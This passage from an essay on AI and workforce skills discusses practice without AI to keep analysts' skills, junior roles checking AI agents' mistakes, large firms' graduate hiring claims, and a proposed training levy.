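Experienced staff need practice too. Suppose an analyst spends half an hour on each fault with AI's help and three hours without it. Working on two faults a week by hand would take six hours instead of one, and the extra five hours are an eighth of a 40-hour week. That time would give the analyst practice and the bank an independent check on its AI.

Indirect evidence suggests that regular practice without AI helps people keep their skills. In the three-year colonoscopy study, doctors who continued to do some examinations without AI did not get worse, but no comparison group used AI all the time. The employer would pay for the practice and would benefit straight away from a more capable overseer, but a busy manager would still be tempted to cancel it. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of practice, as aviation rules do for some kinds of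 flying, so that no bank could gain an advantage by skipping it.

Practice keeps analysts' skills attractive to other employers, and a rival can still hire them. But analysts may prefer a job in which they stay skilled, as in the model by Singh and colleagues, so practice might also help the bank keep them.

#### Junior jobs managing agents

Employers could also hire beginners to supervise AI agents. This is the easiest option to pay for, because beginners do useful work from the start. Hong and colleagues found that the best models met 65% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a person still had to find and fix each mistake. If beginners can find and fix some of these mistakes, their work would again cover much of the cost of their training.

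Finding mistakes in machine-made work takes judgment that beginners do not yet have. Venables expects that the remaining juniors will spend much of their time reviewing such work and will need to reach mid-level work faster than before. They would learn more if they diagnosed some cases themselves first and had an experienced colleague to ask.

These jobs may also keep disappearing. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Each such improvement removes some of the mistakes that are easiest for a beginner to catch. Nobody yet knows whether people who start by managing agents become good at finding faults, since few have done it for long enough. Rivals could also hire these people away as easily as they could other trainees.

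### Employers that still hire graduates

Some large companies say they are hiring more beginners, or about as many as before. *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire* (Fore, 2026) reports that IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring. Salesforce planned to hire 1,000 graduates and interns to help build its AI systems, and Amazon planned to take on 11,000 software engineering interns in 2026, about as many as in earlier years.

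Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, gives employers a reason to do this besides training future experts: young people tend to be the keenest users of AI. That reason may persuade more firms, because they benefit immediately and lose less if the recruit leaves. McAfee co-founded a company that advises businesses on AI, so he has some interest in encouraging its use.

These plans are weak evidence against a general decline in hiring. Interns do not have permanent jobs, and a company that triples its entry-level hiring may be starting from a low number. All three companies sell AI products and want customers to believe that AI creates jobs. Job advertisements on Handshake, a website for entry-level roles, were down 2% from the previous year and 12% from before the pandemic. The announcements also don't show what the recruits will learn. A graduate who builds sales software with AI may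 never investigate a fault in a running system.

As Venables points out, poaching cannot work for every firm. Under a training levy, each employer would pay into a fund according to its payroll, and those that trained beginners would get money back, so a firm that hired only experienced people would help pay for their training. This resembles the tax and subsidy that Afrouzi and colleagues propose, but it rewards training directly. The fund would have to test what trainees could do without AI, or employers could collect money for beginners who had only learned to approve the AI's answers.
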